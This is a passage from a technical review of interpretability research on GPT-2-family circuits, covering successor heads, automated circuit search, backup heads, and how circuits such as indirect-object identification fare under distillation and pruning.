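Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The embedding passes through the first MLP before it reaches the head. For "Monday", the head passes the test if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

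One head can handle both days and numbers because the first MLP in Pythia-1.4B represents each of these tokens roughly as the sum of two vectors, one for its place in the sequence and one for the kind of sequence. Gould and colleagues combined the place vector from the Roman numeral VIII with the sequence vector from "January" and got "August". The method failed for I, V and X, which the model also represents as letters. "I" gave "September" because I is the ninth letter of the alphabet.

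The place vector contains features for the last digit. One feature is active for "2", "32", "February" and "twelve", all of which have a place ending in 2. A simple classifier trained only on numbers to read the last digit also got 94 of 102 other tokens right. These results are good evidence that the model uses a shared representation, although the feature that mattered most was shared by an average of only 58.5% of the numbers with the same last digit.

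### Searching for circuits automatically

Wang et al. and Hanna et al. chose each test by hand. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its components, counting each head's queries, keys and values separately, so later researchers automated the search with methods such as ACDC.

To test the connection from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9, ACDC replaces its signal with the one from a corrupted sentence and measures how far the output is from that of the full model. If this raises the distance from 0.10 to 0.16 and the threshold is 0.01, ACDC keeps the connection and restores the original signal. If replacing the signal in the next connection raises the distance only from 0.10 to 0.102, ACDC deletes that connection, and it stays deleted during all later tests. The result therefore depends on the threshold and the order of testing.

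Edge attribution patching estimates each effect as

$$(u_{\text{corrupt}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot g,$$

where $u$ is the signal sent along the connection and $g$ is the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change at the receiving end. If the signal changes by 0.5 in one direction and the gradient there is −0.4, the estimate is −0.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for all connections. The estimate can be badly wrong when a large change has a different effect from a small one. If a name mover already puts 99% of its attention on "Mary", a slightly weaker signal changes almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero. Removing the signal entirely could still shift its attention to "John".

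Both methods test one connection at a time in a network that is otherwise mostly intact. A backup head does little under these conditions, so an automated search is likely to discard it. Wang and colleagues found the backups only because they removed a whole group of heads.

### Heads that patching can hide

Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined this weakness in general. Let $Y(r,h)$ be the logit difference when the head under test receives its activation from prompt $h$ and the rest of the model runs on prompt $r$, where 1 stands for the original prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Corrupting the head in a normal run gives $Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$, and restoring it in a corrupted run gives $Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$. The difference between the two,

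$$\left[Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)\right] - \left[Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\right],$$

is the interaction, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the model.

Restoring name mover 9.9 adds 2.575 to the logit difference, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it subtracts only 0.294, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. The interaction, which is the second effect minus the first, is −2.281. When heads are ranked by the effect of corrupting them instead of restoring them, 9.9 falls from first to twelfth, and the four backups that most resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

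Induction heads have the opposite problem. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of corrupting them, all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads were in the top 26. When they ranked heads by the effect of restoring them, induction head 5.5 was the only one of the nine in the top 26, ranking 19th with an effect of 0.020. This is probably because the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names, so even with the pointer restored, a name mover has no "Mary" to copy.

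The choice of corrupted prompt can also make the induction heads drop out of the top ranks. When the researchers exchanged the two names instead of using three new ones, none of the four induction heads was among the top 26, even when they ranked heads by the effect of corrupting them. With three new names, head 5.5 had ranked second. Exchanging the names leaves a repeated name in both the original and corrupted sentences, so a signal that marks the repetition is much the same in each. Someone who used only exchanged names could conclude that GPT-2 small solves the task without induction heads.

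Corrupting all 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit works and push it toward the wrong name once the circuit is corrupted. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were there, so "backup" is a doubtful label for them.

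### The same task in other models

Wang and colleagues also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium. They again found a small number of heads with a direct effect on the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters. For each model, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, ablated them as a group and recorded how often the right name was still the top prediction. The table shows each intact model's accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points after each ablation.

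| Model | Intact | Previous-token | Induction | Name mover | S-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4 | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8 | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 58.6 | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

A different kind of head matters most in each model, and ablating the induction heads makes little difference in any of them. Duplicate-token heads could be supplying the pointer in these models, as they partly do in GPT-2 small, but Xu did not test them as a group. The models also differed on the year task. Ablating five heads selected for it lowered performance by 69 points in Pythia 1B, 5 in OLMoE and only 1 in OLMo 1B.

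Some of these differences come from the choice of measure. OLMoE's top prediction was neither name on about 41% of prompts, so an ablation that suppresses such words raises its accuracy without improving its choice between the names. Conversely, ablating its S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. In Pythia 1B, ablating the name movers and S-inhibition heads together reduced the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, although ablating the name movers alone had helped.

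Xu also reports that GPT-2 small cannot do the IOI task, preferring the right name only 57% of the time and ranking it first 13% of the time. This contradicts the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. Xu's prompts are very similar to the original ones, so the low figures probably come from a problem with the test, not the model.

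Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the attention mechanism determines how widely a circuit is spread. In standard attention, each head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention, which many recent models use, saves memory by having several heads share one set. Venkatesh compared Pythia models, which use standard attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, and counted how many heads had to be removed to cause 80% of the possible damage.

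| Model | Attention | IOI task | Copying from repeated random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 |

The difference is large for copying and doesn't follow model size. It was larger still for recalling facts that all the models in a family got right, with 50 heads for Pythia-1.4B and one for Qwen2.5-1.5B. If circuits really are this concentrated, they should be easier to find in recent models, and damage to a single head could matter more.

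Grouped attention may not be the cause, however. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. The single head that Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B each depend on for the IOI task is in the first layer, where damage can spoil the input to everything that follows. The control, a random head from the middle layers, can't rule this out. The comparison may also be uneven, because zeroing one shared set of values in Qwen2.5-1.5B affects six heads at once.

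The IOI scores were also low before any ablation. Pythia-1.4B had a logit difference of only 0.41, compared with the 4.00 that Xu measured in the smaller Pythia 1B on similar sentences. With a baseline that low, a loss of about 0.33 counts as 80% damage. The copying results are more convincing because both families did that task well, apart from the smallest Pythia model.

### Is a complete account still the aim?

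In 2022, Wang and colleagues presented their circuit as evidence that researchers could eventually explain large models in this way. The largest interpretability teams have since turned to other goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". At Anthropic, where researchers first described induction heads, the team had long aimed mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it down into interpretable parts. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that the team now favors work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

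The IOI circuit is still used as a benchmark. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model, even though it fails the strictest completeness test. A partial account can be enough for research on compression. Researchers who know what the name movers do can test whether these heads survive pruning, or survive in DistilGPT-2, a distilled model with half as many layers, without having to explain every other head.

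## Distilling GPT-2 into a model half as deep

In 2019, the AI company Hugging Face distilled GPT-2 small into DistilGPT-2, which has 6 layers instead of 12. According to Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2* model card, the student has 82 million parameters and the teacher has 124 million. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the student reaches a perplexity of 21.1, compared with 16.3 for the teacher. Both models have 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of the same width, so researchers can compare them head by head.

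Haskins and Adams (2025, *Distilled Circuits*) and Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026, *What Survives Distillation?*) looked for GPT-2's known circuits in the student. Both teams matched teacher head 9.1, which processes numbers, to student head 4.1, and both found that the student can't do the IOI task.

### Copied layers and soft targets

In distillation, the developer usually softens the predictions of both models by dividing each logit $z_i$ by a temperature $T$:

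$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first is 7.4 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, but only 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature therefore gives the student more information about the less likely tokens. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}} \log \frac{p_i^{\text{teacher}}}{p_i^{\text{student}}},$$

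which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Hugging Face says DistilGPT-2 was trained in a similar way to DistilBERT, a six-layer student of BERT. BERT is an older model that fills in missing words. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) combined the distillation loss with the ordinary language-modeling loss and a term that aligns the directions of the two models' internal vectors. None of these three terms is specific to particular attention heads.

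Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that Hugging Face initialized the student, DistilGPT-2, with every other layer of GPT-2. *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021) lists the layers used for DistilBERT as 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. If DistilGPT-2 started with the same selection, its layer 3 began as a copy of GPT-2's layer 7 and its layer 4 as a copy of layer 9.

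Copying layers from a trained model gives a smaller model a large head start. Li and colleagues copied six of GPT-2's layers into a new model and trained it for 35 hours on eight GPUs, without a teacher. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 45.2 before fine-tuning, close to the 45.3 of DistilGPT-2, which Hugging Face trained for a week on eight GPUs. The choice of layers also matters. *How to Distill your BERT* (2023) found that students did significantly better on one question-answering benchmark when they started with copies of the teacher's lower layers.

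### The number-sequence circuit

Haskins and Adams mainly studied a counting task. The prompt contains four consecutive numbers among other words ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." and so on), and the model has to predict the fifth. The logit difference between the correct number and the last number in the prompt averaged 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2, so both models can do the task.

To find the circuit, they mean-ablated one head or MLP at a time, using averages from corrupted prompts. They kept every component whose removal lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. In both models, the resulting circuit preserved about 80% of the logit difference when they ablated everything else. When they ablated the circuit instead, the logit difference fell to about −0.3.

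They then matched heads between the models by comparing attention patterns by hand. The last two columns show how much ablating each head changed the logit difference.

| Role | GPT-2 head | DistilGPT-2 head | Change in GPT-2 | Change in DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-member detection | 1.5 | None found | −28% | |
| Number detection | 4.4 | 2.4 | −33% | −88% |
| Moving numbers to the last token | 7.11 | 3.11 | −42% | −73% |
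| Finding the next number | 9.1 | 4.1 | −35% | −78% |

Earlier research had described head 1.5 as a detector of repeated or similar items. Haskins and Adams trained simple classifiers on its output and concluded that it mainly encodes the previous number in the sequence.

The successor head is more specialized in the student than in the teacher. Haskins and Adams converted its output into vocabulary scores, which tests the OV circuit as well as the attention pattern. In the student, the correct next number was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens in 97% of prompts, and the last number in the prompt was among them in only 4%. In the teacher, the figures were 87% and 59%, so the teacher's head often promotes both numbers.

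The MLPs changed too. Haskins and Adams found no counterpart in the student for GPT-2's MLP 8, which slightly favors repeating the last number. GPT-2's MLPs 9 and 10, which help produce the next number, both resemble the student's MLP 4, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Haskins and Adams conclude that the student merged the two. This is plausible, but the two may resemble each other, in which case a copy of either one would resemble both.

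### How much more the student relies on single heads

The percentages exaggerate the difference between the models because the student starts with a smaller logit difference. Ablating the successor head lowers the teacher's logit difference by 35% of 6.11, or 2.1, and the student's by 78% of 3.75, or 2.9. Ablating the head that moves numbers to the last token lowers them by nearly the same amount, 2.5 for the teacher and 2.7 for the student.

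With the successor head removed, GPT-2 assigns the correct number about 53 times the probability of the last number in the prompt, but DistilGPT-2 assigns it only 2.3 times the probability. Haskins and Adams attribute this difference to a lack of backup heads in DistilGPT-2. Activation patching pointed to a second number detector in GPT-2, head 4.10, as a likely backup, while in DistilGPT-2 the effect was concentrated in one head.

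They repeated the ablations in two other pairs of models, BERT with DistilBERT and Llama-3.1-8B with Minitron. Minitron is a four-billion-parameter model from Nvidia that keeps 16 of Llama's 32 layers. Nvidia removed the layers that mattered least to performance on a reasoning benchmark, then used distillation to train the remaining model on 94 billion tokens. The table shows the average percentage by which ablating one component reduced the logit difference on the counting task.

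| Teacher and student | Layers | Average loss, teacher | Average loss, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 12 and 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 12 and 6 | 6.3 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron | 32 and 16 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Some of this increase is expected, because the smaller model spreads its computation over half as many components. If the combined effect of all ablations stayed the same, the average would double. It increased about fourfold for GPT-2 and 2.6- to 2.7-fold for the other two pairs.

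The Llama pair is the best evidence that the student relies more heavily on individual components. Minitron did the counting task slightly better than its teacher, so a lower starting point can't explain its larger losses. Ablating each of eight components reduced Minitron's logit difference by at least 20%, while only two components had that effect in the teacher. On short factual questions, 1.9% of Minitron's components caused a loss of more than 10% when ablated, compared with 0.7% of the teacher's.

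The BERT results are harder to interpret because both models are weak at the task, with logit differences of only 1.17 and 0.49. Ablating a number-detection head lowered performance by 7% in the teacher and 100% in the student, but ablating one MLP lowered it by 77% in the teacher and only 5% in the student. The student therefore tends to rely more heavily on single components overall, but this doesn't hold for every component.

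### Names fail and years survive

Faumi and Sumanathilaka gave both GPT-2 models 1,000 prompts for the IOI task and 1,000 for the greater-than task.

| Measure | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| IOI accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| IOI logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Greater-than accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Probability of all later years together | 0.855 | 0.750 |
| Perplexity on children's stories | 11.5 | 17.6 |
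| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 33.0 | 49.3 |

An accuracy of 35.2% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the student tends to choose the wrong name. Haskins and Adams found the same reversal on their own prompts, with logit differences of 3.26 for GPT-2 and −0.29 for DistilGPT-2.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the student may simply favor the name that occurs more often, since "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, but they did not test this. Wang and colleagues' extra sentence, "Mary had a good day", could test it. Adding that sentence made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name more often, but it should make a student that favors frequent names do so less often.

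The student's failure also shows in how little its layers contribute to the logit difference. The largest contribution from any of them is 0.017, whereas layer 9 of GPT-2 alone adds 2.74 in favor of the right name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka searched the student for heads that resemble GPT-2's name movers and found some with similar attention patterns, but none that attended more to the right name than to the wrong one.

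On the greater-than task, the student keeps 88% of the teacher's probability for later years. This figure makes the student look somewhat better than it is, because a model that ignored the start year and spread its predictions evenly over all endings from 00 to 99 would still score 0.67 for a start year of 1732. Hanna and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the probability of impossible years.

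The contributions to the greater-than answer peak in layer 9 of the teacher and layer 4 of the student. Teacher head 9.1 and student head 4.1 have very similar attention patterns (average correlation 0.945). Faumi and Sumanathilaka call 9.1 the comparison head and infer that the comparison moved into shallower layers in the student. But in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues traced, head 9.1 only brings the start year to the last position and the MLPs do the comparing, so the matched head accounts for only the first half of the computation.

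A correlation across the whole attention pattern is also weak evidence that the two heads treat the start year alike. In three of the five examples that Faumi and Sumanathilaka list, GPT-2's head puts less than 10% of its attention on the start year, so most of the agreement must come from other positions. Haskins and Adams's test of the heads' outputs is stronger evidence that the two do similar work, though it used the counting task.

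Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they did not verify the full path from the start year to the answer. They tested two early heads, 0.1 and 1.5, which are not in Hanna and colleagues' circuit. They found that patching these heads had nearly as much effect in the student as in the teacher.

The paper presents perplexity as a measure that hides the collapse of the IOI circuit, and perplexity indeed doesn't show that one task has failed completely while another has mostly survived. But its rise of about 50% does show that the student is clearly worse overall, since it means the student's probability for the right token is typically only two thirds of the teacher's.

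### Is the student too shallow?

Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives distillation if its critical steps fit within the student's depth. Most of the IOI heads are in GPT-2's layers 6 to 11, which they treat as missing from the student. They present this as a possible explanation that needs testing on more circuits and models.

However, a circuit doesn't necessarily need as many layers as it spans in the teacher. The longest chain in the IOI circuit has four attention steps, from the previous-token heads through the induction and S-inhibition heads to the name movers, so it can fit in six layers. DistilBERT also has six layers and still does the task, with a logit difference of 3.69 compared with BERT's 5.27, although BERT's circuit may be different because BERT can use the words on both sides of a gap.

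Depth also fails to explain a result from Haskins and Adams's other sequence task, in which the numbers are written as words, such as "four, five, six, seven". GPT-2's logit difference was 3.81 and DistilGPT-2's was −1.64, meaning the student gave a higher logit to the last word in the sequence than to the correct next one. Gould and colleagues found that successor heads can handle both digits and number words. If GPT-2 uses the same heads for both, their depth is the same in both tasks, yet the student succeeds only with digits.

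The copied layers suggest a different explanation. Haskins and Adams matched seven heads across the counting and IOI tasks, and four of them have the same head number in both models:

| GPT-2 head | DistilGPT-2 head |
|---|---|
| 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 4.11 | 2.11 |
| 7.11 | 3.11 |
| 9.1 | 4.1 |

With 12 heads per layer, four or more such matches out of seven would happen by chance only about once in 700 cases. The layers also fit, since GPT-2's layers 4, 7 and 9 would be the sources of the student's layers 2, 3 and 4. These heads were probably in place before distillation began and training only had to preserve them, so "remapping" would be the wrong word for what happened to head 9.1.

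This also gives a simple reason why the student lacks head 1.5 and MLP 8. Neither layer 1 nor layer 8 is in DistilBERT's selection.

Under the same selection, the student would have started with 13 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, including two name movers at the end of the circuit, two S-inhibition heads, two duplicate-token heads and both previous-token heads. It would have lacked all four induction heads, an important part of the middle of the circuit, because they are in layers 5 and 6, which the selection leaves out.

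Faumi and Sumanathilaka nevertheless count two of GPT-2's induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, as available in the student, because they matched heads by layer number. The student's layer 5 probably began as a copy of GPT-2's layer 11, so its heads 5.1 and 5.5 may be unrelated to induction. Patching them had a small effect, and the path from the previous-token heads to them had no significant effect. These results provide little evidence about whether the student has an induction circuit elsewhere.

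Haskins and Adams found a likely induction head, 3.10, although it attends more weakly than its match in the teacher. It may derive from GPT-2's head 7.10, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka list as an induction head. If so, it is in the same layer as the copied S-inhibition heads, which could not use its output because heads in one layer run in parallel.

The evidence for inheritance is indirect. Hugging Face says only that the training procedure was similar to DistilBERT's, and some matches don't fit. Haskins and Adams paired name mover 9.9 with student head 5.2 but called the match loose. In the BERT models, where the copied layers are known, they paired teacher heads 4.2 and 4.0 with student heads 1.9 and 0.0, but copying would have put them at 2.2 and 2.0. Either training moved these functions or matching heads by attention pattern was unreliable.

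Comparing the finished student with its initial weights would settle much of this. Distilling several six-layer students, each initialized from a different selection of GPT-2's layers, would better test the depth explanation. One of them should keep layers 5 and 6. If any of these students could still do the IOI task, depth alone could not explain why DistilGPT-2 lost that ability.

### A score that misses the failure

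Comparing circuits by hand takes a lot of work, so Haskins and Adams propose an automatic alignment score. They ablate each component and divide the resulting drop in the logit difference by the largest drop in that model, which gives an influence $I$ between 0 and 1. If an ablation improves performance, the influence is 0. They then match each of the teacher's $n$ components to the student component with the most similar activations, and calculate

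$$A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k \left(1 - \left| I_k^{\text{teacher}} - I_k^{\text{student}} \right| \right).$$

Here $s_k$ is the similarity of the activations in pair $k$. A pair contributes nearly 1 if the two components are similar and equally influential.

The results are difficult to reconcile with how well the students do:

| Teacher and student | Task | Alignment | Logit difference, teacher | Logit difference, student |
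|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron | Counting | 0.98 | 3.54 | 3.91 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Counting | 0.95 | 6.11 | 3.75 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Counting in words | 0.94 | 3.81 | −1.64 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | IOI | 0.92 | 3.26 | −0.29 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | IOI | 0.88 | 5.27 | 3.69 |

DistilGPT-2 scores 0.92 on the IOI task although it prefers the wrong name. DistilBERT can do the task and gets a lower score.

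One reason is that the score averages over all components, most of which do little on any one task. Suppose that 150 of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs have no influence in either model and an average similarity of 0.95 to their matches. Suppose also that the other six carry out the whole task in the teacher, and that their matches have no influence at all. These six pairs then contribute nothing, and the score is

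$$\frac{150 \times 0.95}{156} \approx 0.91.$$

The student could lose the entire circuit and still score above 0.9. Dividing by each model's largest drop also removes any information about how well the model performs. Weighting each pair by its influence in the teacher would make the score much more sensitive to a lost circuit.

The score does respond to general damage. It fell to about 0.2 when Haskins and Adams added strong noise to the student's activations on the counting task. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.77, so values in practice fall within a narrow range. In a separate check with 100 examples, the standard version of the score was 0.865 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on the counting task, but it was 0.945 in the main experiment. That difference is larger than the difference between the counting and IOI scores.

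Eight other versions of the score, which matched components and scaled their influence differently, ranked the three pairs of models in the same order. Haskins and Adams recommend using the score to choose among students that perform about equally well. This is more defensible than treating it as a general measure of whether a circuit survived, but it requires testing the students on the task first.

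### Training the student to match chosen heads

Haskins and Adams suggest that a measure of alignment could be added to the training loss. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) did something similar with a different measure in *Circuit Distillation*. They trained Llama 3 students with one and three billion parameters to match selected heads of an eight-billion-parameter teacher from the same family.

They chose two tasks whose circuits earlier research had described. In entity tracking, the model reads which object is in which box and names the contents of one box. In the theory-of-mind task, it works out what a character believes, such as where Sarah thinks her book is after Tom moves it while she is away. Before distillation, they fine-tuned the teacher for each task. For entity tracking they used arithmetic, which is known to strengthen the circuit, and for theory of mind they used general instructions.

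The method has three steps.

1. Use patching to find the heads that matter for the task.
2. Ablate each of these heads and record the model's accuracy. Match each student head to the teacher head with the most similar result.
3. Train only the student's circuit heads, with a loss that rewards both the right answer and similar activity in the matched heads.

Wadhwa and colleagues measure the effect of every ablation, in the teacher as well as the student, against the student's original accuracy. That baseline cancels out in the comparison, so the distance between student head $h_s$ and teacher head $h_t$ is simply

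$$d(h_s, h_t) = \left|P_t(h_t) - P_s(h_s)\right|,$$

where $P$ is the accuracy after ablating the head. Suppose the student's accuracy is 0.72 and falls to 0.70 without a certain head. Its best match is a teacher head whose ablation also leaves an accuracy of 0.70, even if the teacher started at 0.85 and thus lost much more. Two heads can also do equal damage while having different functions. Wadhwa and colleagues call the matching heuristic.

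To compare the activity of matched heads, they use centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of prompts, they calculate how similar each head's outputs are for every pair of prompts. This gives one table for the student head and one for the teacher head. After centering the tables, $K$ and $L$, they compute

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

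The result is 1 if both heads treat the same prompts as similar and the same prompts as different. The heads can have different widths, because the tables depend only on the number of prompts. The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.5 \sum_{\text{pairs}} (1 - \text{CKA}).$$

The table gives each student's accuracy in percent. The teacher scored 85% on entity tracking and 76% on theory of mind.

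| Training | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 72 | 55 | 58 |
| Answers only, all weights | 75 | 78 | 60 | 63 |
| Answers only, circuit heads | 73 | 77 | 59 | 62 |
| Answers and whole attention layers | 74 | 79 | 59 | 63 |
| Answers and matched heads | 77 | 82 | 64 | 65 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 58 | 63 | 49 | 49 |

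Matching heads gave the best result in every column, although it changed only 11–15% of the student's heads. It beat ordinary distillation by two to four percentage points. Random pairing was easy to beat because it made the students worse than no training. Matching whole attention layers is a fairer comparison because it trains the same weights. Matching heads beat it by two to five points, but the difference was not statistically significant for the larger student on theory of mind.

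Higher accuracy doesn't show that the student adopted the teacher's mechanism, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined the smaller student on new entity-tracking prompts. The average CKA of matched heads had risen from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. Because the training loss rewarded higher CKA, this mainly confirms that the optimization worked.

Two other measurements are more informative because the loss didn't include them directly. In the teacher, some heads attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the right box. In the three student heads that best matched these, attention to that object rose from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 after training on answers alone. The rank correlation between the path-patching effects of student heads and those of their matched teacher heads also rose, from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 for answers alone. The student's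 circuit therefore seems to have become more like the teacher's, though it is still far from identical.

The method requires access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit and a student that can already do the task to some extent. If the student can't do the task, ablation can't reveal which of its heads to match. DistilGPT-2 does not meet this last condition for the IOI task, so it would first have to learn to choose the right name more often than chance.

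## Pruning heads, neurons and weights

Distillation retrains the whole student, so it is hard to tell which of its heads come from the teacher and which are new. Pruning without further training is easier to study because the remaining parts keep their original weights. If a remaining head behaves differently, its input must have changed.

### How many heads a model can lose

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from BERT and from an English-to-French translation model. The translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 heads. Removing one at a time changed translation quality significantly for only eight of them, and four of those removals improved it.

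Backup heads can hide the effect of such single removals. Michel and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that had the lowest importance

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| A_h(x)^T \, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial A_h(x)} \right|,$$

where $A_h$ is the head's output and $L$ the loss. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the output shrank to zero. Taking the absolute value keeps opposite effects on different texts from canceling out. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before performance noticeably declined. Beyond that, it dropped sharply.

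In a smaller translation model, most heads were about equally important during the first two passes through the training data. By the tenth pass, many had become expendable.

### The induction heads of OPT-66B

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, applied the same importance score to the 4,608 heads of OPT-66B. They tested the model on 14 tasks, such as commonsense reasoning and question answering, with zero, one or five examples in the prompt. Average accuracy changed little until they had removed about 70% of the heads. The model could lose only about 20% of its MLPs when the prompt had no examples, and about 10% when it had them.

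To see whether the important heads were induction heads, Bansal and colleagues added up the prefix-matching scores of all heads and tracked the total as they removed heads, starting with the least important. Most of the total remained after they removed 20% of the heads, and it fell steeply only after 40%, so the least important heads were mostly poor at prefix matching. The total copying score fell steadily from the start, so many unimportant heads can copy. Heads that were important for tasks with examples also tended to have higher prefix-matching scores than heads that were important for tasks without them.

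Bansal and colleagues think the overlap supports the idea that induction heads do more than literal copying. But as pruning rose from 40% to 70%, the model lost much of its capacity for matching while average accuracy hardly changed, so these tasks did not need all of that capacity. The overlap could also come from heads with a second function, since function-vector heads tend to have high induction scores too.

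### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Developers can also set individual weights to zero and leave every head and neuron in place. The share of weights set to zero is called the sparsity. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters this way in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*. They mainly used SparseGPT, which removes weights and adjusts the rest so that each layer's output on sample texts stays close to the original.

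They then measured how much sparsity it takes to reduce accuracy on each task by 5% in relative terms, for example from 60% to 57%. The table gives averages for four of the models.

| Task | Source of the answer | Tolerated sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | Training | 30% |
| WebQuestions, question only | Training | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a supporting passage | Training or prompt | 50% |
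| NaturalQuestions with a supporting passage | Training or prompt | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the facts | Prompt | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from examples | Prompt | 60% |

The contradictory passages are the best test of retrieval, because a model that relies on its memory will give the wrong answer. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller models trained from scratch. This fits Olsson and colleagues' finding that tiny and large models have similar loss-based scores. But Jin and colleagues didn't examine any heads, so their results are only indirect evidence that induction heads survive.

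The thresholds also depend on the pruning method. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-8B's score on a fact-recall test fell from 50.6% to 0.2% at 42% sparsity under a method that must zero two of every four neighboring weights. Under a more flexible method at about the same sparsity, the score fell to 25.2%. The rigid pattern also raised perplexity from 9.7 to 103, so it damaged far more than fact recall.

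### Lost answers and demoted answers

A pruned model that answers a question wrongly may still retain the fact. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half of Qwen3-8B's weights with Wanda, a method that ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. They tested the pruned model on questions the intact model had answered correctly both with and without answer options. For 39% of the Swahili questions and 12% of the English ones, the pruned model no longer produced the answer without options but still chose it from a list.

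In such cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among all possible next tokens. Adding one solved example to the prompt reduced the gap between the intact and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Jin and colleagues counted only exact matches, so some facts that seemed lost in their experiments may also have just dropped in rank. A drop in rank doesn't explain every failure. Sampling ten answers recovered 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili, but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu.

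Other recent studies suggest that pruning does not always harm recall first. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, removed 30% of the weights from twelve models and found that the order in which math, code and question answering degraded varied by model. In a separate set of Pythia models, the losses on math and code grew along similar curves as sparsity increased, while question answering followed no common curve and sometimes improved.

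Correct guesses on multiple-choice tests can make a pruned model seem to retain more knowledge than it does. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) tested four small models after removing whole layers. One, a Llama model, scored only 7 percentage points above chance on a multiple-choice knowledge test before pruning. With four options, that is 32%, so a drop to 25% would leave 78% of the original score but none of the measurable knowledge. After correction for chance, the models kept between −5% (below chance) and 68% of their knowledge scores. Function calling, in which a model writes commands for other software, and math declined most.

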